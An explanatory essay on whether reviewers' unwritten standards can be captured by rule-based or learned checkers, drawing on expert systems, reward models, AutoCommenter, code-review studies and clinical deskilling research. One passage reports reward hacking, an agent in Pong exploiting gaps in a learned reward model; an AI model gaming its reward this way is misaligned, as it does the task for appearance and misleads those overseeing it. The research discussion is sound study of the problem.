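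Many exceptions and much revision depend on collective knowledge. To decide that a storm excuses a missing receipt, Ruth has to know what her colleagues would consider fair. Facebook's moderators needed a similar sense of what people find acceptable when they met photographs that the nudity policy's writers had not foreseen. In Collins's own example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding, as a reviewer does, how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on the community's expectations.

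All three kinds help explain why teaching takes personal contact. Answerability fits less well with standards that cannot be stated, because a reviewer who cannot state a standard cannot fully explain a refusal based on it.

### Interviewing experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. This tested how much of their knowledge the specialists could state. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, first published in the mid-1980s, that these programs are never as good as the specialists. They based their argument on five stages of skill. A novice driver follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver notices too many cues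 to follow them all, and so picks a plan that limits which ones matter. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a bend but still has to work out what to do. An expert simply slows down, drawing on experience of thousands of similar situations.

If this is right, experts have stopped using their rules rather than forgotten them. When someone asks for their rules, they recall the ones they learned in school, and a program built from these is competent at best. The brothers quote Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, as saying that when he suggested a rule, the expert would agree and then add that it stops being true once you have seen enough cases. At this point, Feigenbaum complained, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

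MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its builders describe their method in *Knowledge Engineering*. A knowledge engineer, who knew far less about infections than the expert, first worked out with the expert which concepts mattered and how they were connected. Then they wrote rules. One rule concerns a rod-shaped organism from a patient's blood. If it is gram-negative (the result of a standard stain), grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.9 that it is a bacteroides. The engineer reran old cases after each change and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and they repeated the process.

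The slow transfer of knowledge from specialists to programs became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The words that experts used to explain their field to outsiders were often too crude for solving hard problems. Some experts also needed to see similar rules before they could say how strongly a new one should count, although the programs' builders had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. This is what one would expect if experts judge considerations in relation to each other.

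### MYCIN's record

MYCIN nevertheless did well in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists, who did not know that one set of recommendations came from a computer, judged them all, along with the treatment the patients had actually received. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty members and 30% for the student. The best faculty member reached 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN.

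The Dreyfuses' view that rules cannot match experts is therefore wrong as a general claim. A narrower version may still hold, because the test left out much of what doctors do. Doctors had already examined the patients, decided what was worth noting and written it up, which takes the bedside skill that Polanyi thought textbooks could not teach. MYCIN also chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, and *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of its builders' book, recommends the method only for narrow problems with a limited vocabulary. The outside specialists also often disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them chose penicillin, as MYCIN did, while four others wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

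The team never tried MYCIN on hospital wards and retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons* attributes this to what the team had learned about introducing such a program into clinical work, not to the quality of its advice.

MYCIN's rules also left out most of the reasoning behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that writing that reasoning down makes the program easier to understand and modify. It could also help with exceptions. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can make an exception for a child who would die without the drug, but a program that has only the rule can't. The missing reason is an ordinary medical fact that anyone could add, though, so at least some exceptions depend on knowledge that people can state.

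A checker may also reach an expert's verdicts by a different method. In the 1960s Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could work. Chess later supported Papert's point when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching millions of positions a second, which no grandmaster does. The Dreyfus brothers were more accurate about the field's direction. By the late 1990s most expert-system companies had closed, and researchers were turning to programs that learn from examples. An argument against written rules does not exclude such programs.

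### Unsaid or unsayable

In *Knowing How*, a 2001 paper, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. On their view, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for her to ride. They answer Ryle's regress argument by denying that people must consult a fact to act on it. Someone who turns a doorknob acts on the knowledge that this opens the door, without stopping to think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle against replies of this type, arguing that they beg the question against him by explaining intelligent action in terms of inner mental states.

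This dispute matters less to someone building a checker than one might think. Stanley and Williamson add that the rider's knowledge of the way to ride must be practical, and she might have that knowledge without being able to describe it beyond "like this". A reviewer's standard could therefore be knowledge of a fact and still be impossible to write into a rubric.

A more important question is how much of their unspoken knowledge experts could explain if asked. The physician Stephen Henry and two colleagues filmed routine medical appointments, then showed the recordings to the doctors and patients and asked for their thoughts. Henry reports in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that most of their comments involved relational knowledge, things they had simply not noticed during the visit. A few seemed to draw on collective knowledge, such as one patient's remark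 that her doctor was much kinder than the last one. But interviews reveal only what people can say, so this method would tend to find knowledge that can be put into words, regardless of how common such knowledge is.

### When stating a standard costs too much

A firm may also leave out a standard that it could state. Economists study such omissions as incomplete contracts, which do not specify what the parties must do in every circumstance. The parties may be unable to foresee every circumstance, a clause for a rare event may cost more than it is worth, or a court may have no way to verify that the event happened. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield treat the objective that designers give an AI system as a contract that will inevitably have gaps. Courts and shared customs fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A worker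 hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, though the contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid it.

Some invented figures show how sensible omissions add up. Suppose Ruth's firm handles 10,000 claims a year and closed airports affect two of them. If each wrong refusal costs the firm $60 in appeals and ill feeling, leaving out a clause about airports costs $120 a year. Drafting, testing and maintaining the clause would cost $500 a year, so the firm should leave it out. But there may be a thousand equally rare circumstances, which would affect 2,000 claims, a fifth of the total, if they don't overlap. Ignoring them all would cost $120,000 a year and covering them would cost $500,000 a year, so the firm rationally gives up much of Ruth's judgment, even though she could have stated all of it.

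If the cost of a clause falls to $50, perhaps because a language model drafts and tests it, all thousand clauses become worth writing, but knowledge that nobody can state would still be missing. While clauses are expensive, it is hard to tell whether a firm's missing knowledge is too expensive to write down or impossible to state. MYCIN's certainty numbers, for example, mixed the likelihood of an infection with the importance of treating it. Its builders could in principle have asked experts for the two separately, but *Major Lessons* says this needed more precision than the experts were "willing or able to supply".

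The comparison with contracts holds only if Ruth has a settled standard before the claims arrive. If her criteria change as she reads the claims, which annotation researchers call criteria drift, she could not write out the whole standard in advance, however much effort she made. The firm would still have years of her verdicts, and a checker might learn from them.

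## The case that unwritten standards can be learned from examples

Suppose Ruth's firm trained a checker on her old verdicts instead of interviewing her. People who favour this approach can accept Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, because a learning program needs the experts' verdicts but not their explanations.

In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of programming a task that people perform easily but cannot describe, such as recognising a chair. He wrote that engineers could get round it by simplifying the surroundings until fixed rules were enough, or by letting a program infer the rules from examples. Some researchers expected the second method to match people eventually, while others suspected it would be right on average but miss the most informative exceptions.

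Goldberg's equations were also fitted to past verdicts, but they were only weighted sums. With enough verdicts, a modern neural network can learn patterns that a weighted sum can't capture, though more verdicts don't make up for facts missing from its input.

### Reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate or specify, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person watches two clips of the untrained robot moving, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips the person prefers. The robot practises whatever scores highly, which produces new clips for the person to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip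 after another and land upright each time. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores.

To turn scores into predictions, the reward model uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If items A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

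Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 0.9.

Suppose the firm shows Ruth two claims at a time and asks which is more reasonable. The model has learned to associate itemised receipts with approval, so it scores the three dinners at 1.5 and the storm claim at 0.5. Ruth prefers the storm claim, a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.27. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, here −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons. If the adjustment puts the storm claim half a point ahead of the dinners, its probability rises to 0.62 and the penalty for this comparison falls to 0.47.

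The correction does not tell the model why Ruth preferred the storm claim. If the file mentions the closed airport, the model might learn that a closed airport excuses a missing receipt. Otherwise it might learn that hotels are better than restaurants, or that receipts don't matter. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet, but the standard model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

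Their remedy is to have a language model generate possible reasons for choosing each option, condense these into a few named dimensions, and make the preference model focus on them. They tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. In both experiments, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than random ones, and people's corrections to the model's inferences could improve the predictions further. Learning from examples therefore seems to work better when a person or a model can identify plausible reasons for the choices.

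A learned standard can improve on a written one. In the racing game Enduro, the people comparing clips for Christiano and colleagues rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. An agent trained on their choices did better than one trained with a similar method on the game's own score. But the results across seven Atari games were mixed, and in one game the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level.

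Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered, and the agent exploited what it had missed, an early example of reward hacking. This is a problem for a firm that plans to train a checker on an archive and then stop using reviewers. Once people adapt their work to the checker, some of that work will be unlike anything in the archive, and somebody will have to judge it.

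The formula also gives each item a single score, even when the reviewers making the choices want different things. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that no number of two-item comparisons can show which preferences tend to go together, but asking people to pick the best of three items can.

### Google's AutoCommenter

AutoCommenter applies this approach at Google, using a model trained on the company's own code reviews. Each training example pairs a source file with the location of a reviewer's comment and the best-practice page the comment linked to. Given a new file, the model predicts which lines break which guideline and gives each prediction a confidence score. The developer sees a comment with a summary of the page. The guidelines were already written down, so the model mainly had to learn when each one applies, which is the skill Ryle's poor chess player lacked.

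Three of AutoCommenter's developers, each with more than ten years' experience building static analysis tools such as linters, examined the 50 pages it cited most often and judged that violations of 33 of them were beyond traditional static analysis. They initially disagreed about roughly 15% of the pages, usually because a guideline was ambiguous or contained several rules.

Vijayvergiya and colleagues found that good results on old reviews did not guarantee that developers would like the tool's comments. They gave the tool to about 3,000 volunteers in July 2022. Some months later, only about 54% of the comments that volunteers rated had a positive rating. Fifteen developers from partner teams then assessed about 370 of the rated comments and judged 60% useful, well short of the 80% the researchers wanted.

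Some of the unpopular comments were correct but trivial, such as a request for a missing full stop, which human reviewers often let pass. Others applied a rule to cases that should have been exceptions. Google discourages command-line flags (settings that users supply when they start a program) in shared libraries, but some libraries depend on flags by design, and AutoCommenter sometimes posted comments against new flags in those libraries too. It had also learned to recommend one C++ function over a similar one, even where the other was the right choice.

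The team dealt with these problems largely by hand. It stopped AutoCommenter from citing 22 of the pages and rewrote the summaries of the ones the tool cited most often, which was enough to reach 80%. In July 2023 it turned the tool on for a randomly chosen half of Google's developers. The team detected no significant change in the length of reviews, the time developers spent on them or the number of rounds, but developers wrote code slightly faster. All developers got the tool that October. The team estimates that they act on about 40% of its comments.

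Of the past human comments that linked to a best-practice page, 68% linked to a page that AutoCommenter has cited at least once, though it would not necessarily have made the same comments. Just 85 pages account for 90% of its comments but only 35% of the human ones, so it concentrates on a narrower range of problems than reviewers did. The model dates from 2022 and could process only about 200 lines of code at a time. Newer models can process far more, which should help with context from elsewhere in the code.

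### What reviewers leave off the record

A better model would still have to learn from an incomplete record. AutoCommenter's training data left out reviewers' comments that had no link. Reviewers may also point out a problem once and expect the author to fix it throughout. If a file has ten badly named variables and the reviewer comments only on the first, the training example marks that name as a violation and implicitly treats the other nine as acceptable. Violations can also go unmarked when reviewers look only at changed lines or don't know every guideline.

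In Google's data, 85% of the files had exactly one linked comment. When the developers inspected predictions counted as errors, they found that several comments on the same file would often have been justified. The missing comments therefore distorted the test results as well as the training.

Approvals are especially hard to learn from. A reviewer who decides that a flag in a library is justified may write nothing, just like a reviewer who doesn't notice it. This may be one reason AutoCommenter did not learn the exception for libraries. In Ruth's archive, the storm claim may appear only as a payment above the cap, and a model could learn from it that she is lenient about hotels.

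Records also go out of date. Google changed its guideline on Python imports in early 2022, but AutoCommenter had learned the previous version from older comments and kept enforcing it until volunteers complained. Retraining would have been slow and expensive, so the team blocked the outdated comments with a filter.

People who favor learning from examples can reply that these are faults in record-keeping. Reviewers could mark every instance of a problem, note what they deliberately let pass, and give reasons. This would probably help, but it would take up the expert time that the checker is meant to save. It would also require reviewers to explain their judgments, which learning from examples was supposed to make unnecessary.

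### Turning choices back into principles

Even when a trained checker reproduces its reviewers' verdicts, its builders may not know what standards it has learned. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to recover the standards behind people's choices between chatbot answers. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts with people's judgments. It shows a language model two answers and the person's choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the method keeps those that best match people's choices. To test the final list, a model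 uses it to predict choices that were not used to produce it.

Language models already share many of the annotators' preferences, so a model might predict the choices well even with a useless list. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice in one dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. In a larger test, the figures were 34% and 61%. The list evidently contained some information about the choices, although guessing would have been right half the time.

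These principles describe patterns in the annotators' choices, but the annotators may never have used them. Several lists of principles can explain the same data equally well. Some lists for the original, unreversed choices included a preference for wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably did not follow consciously.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three datasets with six combinations of models. A language model with a list of principles in its prompt reproduced 64.5% of new choices on average. When the researchers instead counted each principle as a separate vote and took the majority verdict, they reproduced 60.7% of the choices and matched the language model's verdicts only 73% of the time. The list did not specify how to weigh the principles against each other, so the model was doing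 much of the weighing itself.

Clearer principles reduced this dependence. After Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote marginal ones, the two methods agreed 78% of the time and were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% for the model and 64.6% for the vote. But in more than a quarter of cases, different models still disagreed about which answer a given principle favoured.

Criteria derived from people's choices may not predict those choices better than criteria from other sources. *PReMISE* (2026) audited several kinds of rubric on four preference datasets. A method that derived 20 criteria from preferences was 68.7% accurate, while one that derived four criteria from a task description was 68.2% accurate. On average, fewer than one of the 20 criteria applied to a given prompt, so much of the accuracy probably came from the model applying them.

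Rubrics can do better on a narrower task. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) studied the Chinese search service Yuanbao and found that a detailed rubric raised a model's agreement with human verdicts on sets of search results from 68.7% to 79.3%. The human judges had rated the results on four named qualities, such as usefulness and freshness, so part of their standard was already in words. Giving all the criteria equal weight lowered agreement by only 0.3 percentage points, much as Dawes would have expected.

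### What the principles miss

For open-ended chatbot answers, recovered principles reproduce roughly two-thirds of people's choices. Some of the remaining choices reflect disagreement and inconsistency among the people choosing, which no checker could reproduce. But Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) show in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that others are predictable. They trained a network to describe the difference between two answers using about four features from a set of 32, such as using emojis or refusing a request, and had a language model put each feature into words.

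The readable features were tested on seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model that read the answers directly scored 0.766. The features accounted for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third can't be random error, because random errors don't help predict new choices, so the reward model had learned something about people's choices that the features left out.

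This is good evidence that a machine can learn standards nobody has written down, but they may be standards no one would endorse. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it refused the request, after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues found that these users often preferred toxic content to a refusal. A reward model trained on their choices would learn this preference along with any good judgment they showed.

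Some of what the principles miss may be simple features that people don't think to mention. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities in chatbot responses, such as factuality and safety, and then rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not covered, were at least as closely related to the ratings as textual measures of the seven qualities. People did favour models that others perceived as strong on the qualities they valued, so this result may be partly due to flaws in the textual measures. Participants whose written feedback asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings, so they could state this preference once they had seen real answers.

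Breaking a judgment into separate criteria can also lose information. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people who compared whole outputs preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. When people scored outputs with a rubric, the better one scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Part of the problem was this rubric's design, because the scores ranked the outputs correctly much more often without the items that deducted points.

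Preference data also can't reveal a standard that none of the comparisons tests. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 different models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to respond. In the other, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and people were much less likely to choose answers that stressed sustainability. If the answers in the first dataset hardly differed on sustainability, neither training a reward model on them nor deriving a list of principles from them could have captured that preference.

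## The case that review does more than produce verdicts

Suppose Ruth's firm trained a checker that agreed with her on every claim. People who hold the fourth position think the firm would still lose something, because Ruth would no longer teach new employees or be answerable to claimants. After a few years away from the claims, she might also be unable to tell whether the checker had gone wrong. If hotel prices rose, nobody would be reading the claims that show the cap is too low.

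Most of these losses matter because they can make later verdicts worse. Someone may have to judge a case that the checker gets wrong, or decide what it should look for next. If that never happened, the lost knowledge and skill would matter little to the firm, much as few firms mind that their accountants no longer add up columns by hand. The loss of answerability could matter even when a refusal is correct, because the claimant may still be owed an explanation from a person.

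### What developers get from review

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft expect of code review with what it delivers. They interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams and watched them review code. They also sorted 570 review comments by topic and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Forty-four percent of the programmers ranked finding defects as their top reason for review. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while twice as many suggested improvements to working code, such as making it easier to read. Most of the defect comments were about small logic errors, such as an overlooked corner case. Monperrus uses the gap between the programmers' stated aim and their comments to argue that reviewers are poor at their main job, whereas Bacchelli and Bird stress the other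 benefits that developers described.

Learning was one reason for review. All but one of the interviewees brought it up, though the interviewers had not planned to ask about it. About 38% of the programmers placed knowledge transfer among their top three reasons for review, but only 8% of them, and no managers, ranked it first. Nearly as many chose keeping the team aware of changes. Some programmers added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would hear about a change before it went in.

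It is harder to show that people learned from review. Only 12 of the 570 comments pointed an author to documentation or other resources, and Bacchelli and Bird acknowledge that they have no "hard evidence" that knowledge spread, only people's reports that it did. Comments are a poor measure of learning, since a reviewer can learn by reading without commenting, and people settle many questions in person.

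In the survey, 82% of the programmers said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. If people get to know files partly by reviewing them, today's reviews also prepare future reviewers. A company that stops human review may not notice the difference until it needs someone who understands the code.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, according to the early employee who brought it in. Review also made it more likely that more than one person would know each piece of code, and finding bugs was a welcome extra. The researchers interviewed 12 employees, surveyed developers about a recent change and analysed the logs of 9 million changes. Of the 44 developers who answered the survey, only two said that the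 comments on their change had found a bug, but all 44 considered review at Google valuable.

The logs contain two possible signs of learning. Developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, though this may be because reviewers trust experienced colleagues and comment less on their work. Developers had also seen clearly more files through editing and reviewing together than through editing alone, but they may not have understood every file they opened. Neither company compared teams that had review with similar teams that didn't, so these studies are better evidence of what people use review for than of what they would lose without it.

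Google's reviewers also help to correct the checkers. Its review tool displays automated warnings beside the human comments, and both authors and reviewers can mark a warning as "Not useful". Google then fixes or disables checkers that get many such clicks, which Sadowski and colleagues consider critical for keeping developers' trust. If the reviewers left, authors could still mark warnings, but they have a motive to dismiss inconvenient ones. Reviewers can also report problems they spot that the checker missed, which can't be done by marking warnings.

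Human involvement has costs too. Some of the people interviewed at Google described colleagues who dragged out reviews or withheld approval to get their way.

### What practitioners expect from AI reviewers

Both of these studies predate coding agents. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (July 2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues tried to infer how agents affect these benefits from what practitioners write online. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, kept about 9,100 recent ones that were about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100. A language model labelled the claims in each document under three sets of instructions: one neutral, one focused on ways AI might harm review, and one focused on ways it might help. Every label had to come with a verbatim quote. This produced 4,838 distinct labels supported by 109,951 quotes.

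The researchers then built a causal map from this material, with 26 factors, such as reviewer skill and code quality, and 67 links between them. A link from one factor to another means practitioners say that more of the first leads to more (or less) of the second. The team drew the map largely by hand because the 15,029 causal statements a language model had extracted were shallow and repetitive. They checked each link against the quotes and marked three whose direction practitioners dispute.

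According to this map, attentive review gives a team a sense of ownership of its code, passes knowledge from senior to junior developers and maintains reviewers' skills. When reviewers skim agents' code to keep up, the team builds up "comprehension debt", meaning code that works but that nobody on the team understands, and this makes the next review even shallower. If an agent does the review, people read even less of the code. The debt can also grow when people review carefully but look only at the overall design and leave the individual lines to the machine. The map also includes positive effects. For example, AI assistance can make reviewers more effective, and suspicion of AI-written code can make them read more closely.

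These are opinions, and the map doesn't measure how strong its links are. A claim repeated in a hundred blog posts can still be false. Some of the writers sell review tools, and language models may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues present the map as a theory for others to test, and accept that another team might have drawn it differently. The map is useful for deciding what to measure. It also shows that the fourth position is common among people who do this work, but not that the losses they fear have happened.

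### Doctors who go back to working unaided

Loss of skill is easier to measure in colonoscopy, where doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. They don't replace the doctor, but the colonoscopy studies are still relevant to what happens to people's judgment when they exercise it less on their own.

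*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were part of a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before its introduction and three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

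The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 47%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and focused without it.

That is plausible, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, or the doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which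 could also happen if those rates were partly luck. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI.

The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If doctors had only become dependent on the AI, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before. Perhaps the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance had already slipped. In either case, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed between the two unaided periods.

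*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, identified this as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for such a loss and did not find it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But over three years, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

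*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Norway in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require laboratory results. The table gives the rates over 5,013 colonoscopies.

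| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate was significantly different after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty still includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

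Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The Japanese results fit this explanation less well, because doctors there seem to have worked both with and without AI throughout. It is reasonable to worry that experienced doctors lose skill, but so far only one uncertain study supports this. The doctors in all three studies still examined every patient themselves. Reviewers who are replaced by an automated checker may stop practising altogether, and could lose more skill than these doctors did.

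### What a signature is worth

Many professions make a named person answer for a decision. In the United States, a licensed engineer has to sign and seal the plans for a large building, and so takes personal responsibility for them. Missouri enforced this duty after two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people. A design change had hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper one's connections. The engineering firm approved the steel fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections would hold. The engineers had expected the fabricator to design the connections, while the fabricator thought the engineers already had. The engineer whose seal was on the plans had left this part of the work to a colleague. Both engineers lost their Missouri licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

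The seal showed who had to answer for the collapse, but it didn't lead anyone to check the connections. The threat of losing a licence can make people careful only if they have the time, information and skill to examine what they sign.

The same applies to someone who signs off a checker's verdicts. Suppose the firm's checker approves 10,000 claims a year, 100 of them wrongly, and Ruth has to sign them all. If she reads one in twenty closely and catches every error in those, she stops about five bad claims. Her signature on the other 9,500 adds no assurance to the checker's verdict. The firm can still blame her for the errors, though she had little chance of preventing most of them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Ruth would also struggle to explain a decision she had only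 signed, beyond repeating the checker's verdict.

Records of approval don't show how closely anyone examined the code. Agarwal and colleagues studied public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author approving their own work.

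Monperrus complains that such approvals give no real assurance. His complaint would also apply to approvals of the regulated code he would leave to human reviewers, unless those reviewers had time to examine it properly.

### Supplying the benefits separately

People who favour checkers can accept all of this and reply that there are better ways to get the same benefits. A company could mentor new developers without holding up a colleague's work for a day. It could also have agents explain every change (as Monperrus proposes), audit a sample of verdicts and let people appeal to a human.

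Defenders of review can answer that a reviewer has to understand a change to judge it, while nobody has to read a generated explanation. This is a fair point about incentives, but the Microsoft study only partly supports it. Developers there described understanding the code as the hardest part of reviewing, but some also complained of reviewers who commented on formatting and missed the real mistakes. Those reviewers may not have learned much.

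There is some evidence that machines can teach skills that last after the help ends. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026) tested a system that showed trainees the path of an expert's movements as they practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot. The trainees did better than a control group in sessions without the guidance, and led on six key measures at the final assessment. The less experienced doctors in Norway, whose system was built to find polyps rather than to teach, improved only while the AI was running. A company that wants its checker to pass on knowledge may therefore have to design it for that purpose. That may be harder than teaching stitching, because a reviewer's sense of what colleagues will accept has no single expert path to display.

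Regular unaided practice is another possible substitute, but the evidence on it is mixed. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI and their detection rate still fell, while the Japanese doctors' unaided rate did not fall. Hospitals can at least watch for a decline by recording detection rates for individual doctors, as Norway's national registry does. A firm could do something similar by having its reviewers judge a few cases before they see the checker's verdict.

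Appeals, which social platforms also use, mainly catch errors that someone cares enough to challenge. The claimant caught in the storm would probably appeal, but the one with the three dinners would not. A random audit can catch both kinds of error. If Ruth audited 200 of the 10,000 approved claims, she could expect to find two of the 100 bad ones, and the firm could estimate roughly how often its checker wrongly approves a claim. But she would be reading 98% fewer claims than before, and two mistakes a year would give the firm little evidence for deciding how to change the policy.

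## Code review: what passes the tests and is still rejected

Programmers have used automated checks alongside human review for decades, so code review offers some of the best evidence of what the checks miss. On most shared projects, a developer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which is a set of edits with a short explanation. An automated system runs the project's tests and linters on the edits, which is called continuous integration. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, then reads the edits and either merges them into the shared code or asks for changes. When a maintainer rejects a change that passed every test, they are either applying a standard that the tests don't contain or making a mistake.

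### What reviewers object to

Most tests catch only faults that affect what a program does. In 2009 Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius sorted 388 defects from reviews of industrial code and 371 from reviews of students' code. About 75% did not affect the program's visible behaviour. The researchers called these evolvability defects, because they make code harder to understand or change, and divided them into problems of documentation (including misleading names), visual layout and structure. The other quarter were functional defects, such as faulty logic or a missing check on an input.

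This doesn't mean tests miss three-quarters of what matters. One logic error can do more harm than ten confusing names, and linters catch some of the layout problems. Authors also tend to test their code before review, which removes functional defects that reviewers would otherwise have found.

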